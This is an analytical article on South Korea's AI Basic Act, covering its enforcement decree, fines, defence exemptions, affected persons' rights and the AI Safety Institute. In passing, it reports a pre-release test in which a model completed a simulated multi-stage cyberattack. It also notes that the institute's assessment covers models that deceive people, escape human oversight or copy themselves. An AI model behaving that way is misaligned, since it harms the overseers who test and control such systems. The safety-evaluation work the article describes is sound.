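On 29 October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, said it had asked the ministry for 19 changes, according to the Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). It wanted the law to distinguish AI that a company uses only for its own work from AI it sells, unless the system is high-impact. It also wanted a narrower definition of generative AI, because the current one might cover a program that only predicts a score.

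Some of the federation's requests were for more regulation. Companies that build services on someone else's AI often can't get the information they need to comply, because the Act only calls on developers to try to provide it. The federation proposed making this mandatory. In exchange, companies would no longer have to publish how they meet their duties for high-impact AI. A company that turned another's general-purpose product into a high-impact service would be responsible for managing the risk.

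The federation also asked the ministry to finish its own rules. The ministry had published draft notices on the duties for high-impact AI in March and on the safety of high-performance AI in July, but had finalized neither. The Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reports that the ministry was also revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and aimed to finish by January 2027, or by the end of that June at the latest. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that the meaning of "significant impact" belongs in binding law, not in a notice. As with Article 40, companies have to rely on something the ministry can change by itself.

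### Fines that may be too small and too late

The grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027. The government can extend it without a new law, because it promised at least one year and set no final date. At the end of October the Busan Ilbo still described the period as lasting at least one year, and there was no sign of a decision to extend it. An extension seems likely to me only for the duties whose rules are unfinished; the duty to tell users that a service runs on AI is much clearer.

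Other critics object that the penalties are too light. The maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns 1 trillion won, so a large firm could treat it as a minor expense. The government could not impose any fines until at least two years after the Assembly passed the law. The business daily Edaily's *“AI 사고, 과태료 3000만원이 문제가 아니다”…집단소송 대비해야* (2026) reported a warning that companies should worry less about the fine than about large damages claims and class actions if high-impact AI causes harm.

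Lawsuits could make up for weak fines, but the Act does little to help the people who would sue. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the Assembly's research service, told the November seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with compensation or with how developers and operators should share responsibility. Jeong also wanted the Assembly to assess the effects of any new rules before adding them.

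There is a fair case for small fines while companies cannot tell whether a duty applies to them, because heavy fines would punish some companies for guessing wrong. That case weakens once the ministry has published its final notices and guidelines.

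## What did he say about safety and the AI Safety Institute, and what did the law provide?

The government opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024, the day after the science committee approved the Act. In remarks for the opening, Yoo called safety a precondition for lasting AI development and said the institute would become a research hub for the Asia-Pacific. The Act only partly secures that safety. The institute can test AI models but cannot demand access to them. The duties for the most powerful models apply to few systems, if any, and the Act gives people harmed by AI no remedy of their own.

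### From the Seoul summit to Pangyo

In May 2024 South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments on the risks and uses of AI. After the ministers' session, Yoo's predecessor, Lee Jong-ho, announced that Korea would open a safety institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state institute in Daejeon, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). Korean officials then visited the UK, the US and Japan to see how similar bodies worked.

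Yoo's ministry presented the finished plan in October. The Asia Business Daily reported that the institute would have three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, and an office in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Its official goal, which Yoo repeated in November, was to be a global safety hub representing the Asia-Pacific.

The institute's staff was small for such a goal. It opened with eight people on loan from ETRI. It planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The British institute, opened a year earlier, employed about 130 people and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year. Japan and Singapore belonged to the same international network of safety institutes, so Korea was not the only candidate to lead the region.

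Partners made up for some of this. On opening day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed an agreement to work with the institute on policy research, evaluation and technology. They included the internet companies Naver and Kakao, the telecoms company KT and Seoul National University, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). The international network had ten members, among them the US, the EU, Canada and France, and had launched in San Francisco a week earlier. Korea agreed to study with Japan and Singapore why AI gives different answers to the same question in different languages, a sensible project for countries whose languages the big American developers are less likely to test thoroughly.

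The institute's first director was Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. He said at the opening that the institute would help Korean companies reduce risks that might hold them back in world markets, and would not act as a regulator. He had already talked with European officials about how Korean firms might get exemptions from some rules when they entered the European market. He also hoped the AI Basic Act would be compatible with the EU's law.

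Companies may be more willing to tell a testing body about a fault if it cannot fine them, which is a reason to keep it separate from the regulator. But Kim's institute was also supposed to help those companies sell their products abroad, so outsiders have reason to look closely at any favourable result it publishes.

### What Article 12 added

The institute opened a month before the Assembly passed the Act, so it did not need the law to exist. Under Article 12, as Chang and colleagues summarise it, the science minister "may" operate a safety institute. The enforcement decree adds rules on how the institute is designated and run. The Act and decree give the institute a firmer legal basis than an administrative decision did and would make it more awkward for a later minister to close, though they do not oblige the minister to keep it.

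Article 12 also gave the institute no way to obtain models from companies that prefer not to share them. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (August 2026) reported that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for inspecting a model before its release. By then the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all of them already on the market. The evaluations included tests of whether the models could help with cyberattacks.

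Testing before release lets a developer fix or withhold a model before the public can misuse it. Money Today reports that the British institute received OpenAI's latest model before release and tested it on a simulated company network. In two of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-stage attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the US, a Commerce Department centre tests models from five leading developers before release.

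The science ministry answered that Korea leads in publishing evaluations of commercial models, and that Japan, Singapore, the EU and several others had published none. This did not address the complaint, and the ministry did not say whether it would introduce testing before release. The answer also understated Britain's work, since the British report on the OpenAI model was public.

A new law may not be the only way to do so. Money Today describes an American arrangement that depends on companies taking part, and a proposal to give government testers up to 30 days' access was still under discussion. Korea has less influence over OpenAI or Google than the US government does, but it could more easily ask Kakao and Naver, which joined the institute's consortium on the first day.

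The institute published its first evaluation in December 2025, and it tested a Kakao model, Kanana Essence 1.5. The model scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from 2024, so the comparison shows little about how Kanana measured up to its competitors at the time. The ministry presented the evaluation mainly as a way to develop Korea's own testing tools, and it is more convincing as that than as an assessment of Kakao's model.

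In October 2025 Kim said the institute would use sharply increased funding in 2026 to expand its testing and work more closely with groups such as Scale AI, an American data and evaluation company. In the same interview, reported in Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, he said that safety institutes around the world were turning from hypothetical threats towards malicious use. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* still covers both, listing models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could deceive people, escape human oversight or copy themselves without permission. According to KDI, a state economic research institute, Kim also announced in 2026 a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence on AI risks.

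### Duties for the most powerful models

The Act addresses dangers from the most powerful models, whatever people use them for, in Article 32, and dangers from high-impact AI in Articles 33 to 35. A single system can fall under both sets of rules.

The enforcement decree applies Article 32 to models trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers. Several accounts wrongly describe the threshold as a number of operations per second, including Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) and the main text of an English version of the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ministry's attachment to that release gives the threshold as cumulative operations, as does Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), which summarises the decree in force. The confusion probably comes from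 the abbreviation "FLOPS", which can mean either a number of operations or a speed.

If the threshold were a speed of 10^26 operations per second, no company would have to comply with the duty, because a computer that fast would far outpace any in existence. A total of 10^26 operations is a great deal of computing but possible. A data centre performing 10^19 operations per second would reach it by training a model for about 116 days without a break.

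The threshold is high even as a total. When the ministry presented its draft in September 2025, it said no model in Korea or abroad had reached 10^26, though it expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The EU's equivalent threshold is 10^25, a tenth as much. The ministry preferred the American figure of 10^26, which also appears in California's law on frontier AI.

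The decree also requires that the model use the most advanced AI technology and be likely to have wide and significant effects on basic rights. A developer whose model passes 10^26 could therefore still argue that Article 32 does not apply. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as the National Human Rights Commission advised in December 2025, would bring in more models, but their developers could still make that argument.

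According to the law firm Baker Botts, a draft ministry notice adds incident-handling procedures and reporting deadlines for companies that meet all three conditions. The companies report to the ministry, which did not have to include the institute's tests in the process.

### Duties for high-impact AI

The rules on high-impact AI will affect more companies. Under the decree, a provider must publish the main points of its risk-management plan, its plan for explaining the system's results and its measures to protect users. It must also publish the names and contact details of the people who supervise the system, though it can leave out trade secrets. It must keep the supporting documents for five years.

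A company that is unsure whether its system counts can ask the ministry, which normally has 30 days to answer and can extend that once by 30 days. The answer depends on where the system operates and how severe and frequent its risks to basic rights are. The ministry's draft did not require a service provider to repeat measures that the developer of the underlying AI had already taken. This avoids duplicate work, but a developer may know little about how a hospital or lender will use its product.

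The draft decree also specified that a company's impact assessment should cover the groups its system affects, the rights at stake and the steps the company will take to prevent harm or make up for it. The ministry's example was a recruitment system that discriminates against applicants by sex. The Act only requires companies to make an effort to carry out an assessment, so a company could skip it.

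### Why does the Act ban nothing?

Civic groups wanted the law to ban some uses of AI, as the EU does with emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Korean Act, by contrast, classes the analysis of faces and fingerprints in criminal investigations as high-impact AI, which the police may use under conditions.

The government gave two reasons for not banning particular AI systems, according to Chang and colleagues. Only the EU had done so, and bans could hold back the industry. The first reason would apply equally to any new protection that Korea might be early to adopt. The second is more serious, because a badly drafted ban can catch harmless products, but it is an argument for drafting a short and precise list of bans.

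Lee Hae-min, the opposition member who supplied the term "high-impact AI", defended the omission differently. She told reporters that regulation must be practical and that "you cannot regulate imagination", the Asia Business Daily reported. She thought a basic act should be flexible enough for specific laws to build on it later, and compared it to traffic rules, which helped the car industry grow.

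Her first point is weak for uses that already exist. Writing for APC, Byoung-il Oh points to AI in recruitment and to cameras meant to identify and track people and predict crimes, which the police have reportedly finished testing. Her point about flexibility is better, because the government can add new areas of high-impact AI by decree, but the draft decree added none. The human rights commission complained that the draft did not specify the areas that pose risks to safety and rights, although the Act had left this to the decree. It asked the government to at least treat as high-impact the uses that other countries prohibit.

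That would have been a reasonable compromise, because companies could have kept selling emotion recognition but would have had to manage its risks and put a person in charge of it. Chang and colleagues list other uses whose status under the Act is unclear, including AI that helps courts reach decisions and AI that people use to influence elections.

The civic groups had written a full bill, which the Democratic Party member Kim Nam-geun presented to the Assembly as a petition on 3 December 2024. The science committee had approved the merged text a week earlier, so the petition came too late to influence it. The groups intended their bill partly as a basis for future amendments.

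### Defence, national security and the police

Article 4 leaves the details of its exemption for defence and national security to the enforcement decree. Chang and colleagues call the exemption a "toxic provision" and say it first appeared in the committee's merged text.

In the judiciary committee on 17 December 2024, two weeks after martial law, Kim Yong-min told Yoo that leaving the definition to a decree would let the government exclude almost anything. He asked whether AI could be used to track people, as Assembly members' locations had been tracked during martial law. He suggested treating defence AI as high-impact AI instead of excluding it. The Asia Business Daily reported that Yoo left defence to later legislation, if it proved necessary.

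Yoo's answer was normal for a basic law, and the EU also excludes military and national security AI from its Act. But Kim had asked what would protect people in the meantime, and Yoo did not say. Until a separate law exists, the Act's safeguards do not apply to exempt systems.

No such law appears to have followed by late 2026. The Ministry of National Defense did create a post of assistant minister to support the development and use of AI and other advanced technology, according to its draft amendment to the decree on defence acquisition. The post may help the armed forces adopt AI faster, but it does not limit how they can use it.

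The draft enforcement decree confirmed much of Kim's worry. It let the defence minister, the head of the National Intelligence Service and the commissioner general of the National Police Agency designate the AI that the exemption covers, although all three run organisations that might want to use such systems. The human rights commission called these powers arbitrary and too broad, and wanted the national AI committee to deliberate on each exclusion, according to *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025), a joint statement by PSPD and other civic groups.

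The police commissioner's role is the hardest to justify. Police mostly deal with ordinary crime, which the EU's national security exemption does not cover. A Korean system for tracking suspects could be high-impact AI when police use it in a criminal investigation, but it would be exempt if the commissioner decided that it serves only national security.

### People who are affected but are not users

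The Act defines "affected persons", a term the critics welcomed. Article 3 recognises affected persons' right to a clear explanation of the main reasons for an AI decision, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. They can also report a suspected violation to the ministry. Chang and colleagues count these provisions among the real improvements on the government's earlier text.

But the Act does not turn the principle into duties that such people could enforce. As in Park's example of automated hiring, it mostly protects the organisation that uses a product, not the person at risk. Chang Yeo-kyung, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, gave another example in *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), an interview with Kim Seong-i. A hospital that uses AI to diagnose cancer counts as a user and has no duties under the Act, while the patient is merely affected. Chang considers this the law's biggest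 flaw. She wants people to have a right to know when a company has trained AI on their data and to opt out, and she wants companies to document how their algorithms work.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. Lee points to the January 2026 scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would at most have required a label on the pictures. A separate law on sexual violence punishes making such images for distribution with up to five years in prison, and a 2024 law made it a crime to view them. This supports the view of Yoo and Lee Hae-min that specific laws can deal with specific harms. The approach works for deepfakes because the Assembly had already passed laws against them, but no comparable law specifically protects job applicants rejected by a biased system.

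### What became of the commission's advice

The human rights commission issued its opinion on the draft decree on 21 December 2025, a month before the Act took effect. Besides its points on high-impact AI, defence and the computing threshold, it asked for duties to protect affected people, such as patients and applicants for jobs and loans. It wanted companies to keep their safety documents for ten years instead of five, and to reassess a system's impact before significantly changing its functions. It also wanted public bodies to be able to request the documents behind an assessment, and human rights experts to sit on the national AI committee and in the groups that write the guidelines. It asked the ministry to remove from the rules on fact-finding investigations the exceptions that the Act did not authorise.

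The commission can only advise. On 24 December the ministry announced that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). It also rejected industry's request to suspend the Act's obligations, although companies did get a delay in fines. The commission did not get its two most easily checked requests. The decree in force still has the threshold of 10^26 operations and the five-year retention period.

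The government revised the decree in July 2026, after a partial amendment of the Act. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists changes concerning public procurement, start-ups and support for "AI-vulnerable groups", who can receive help using AI products and services.
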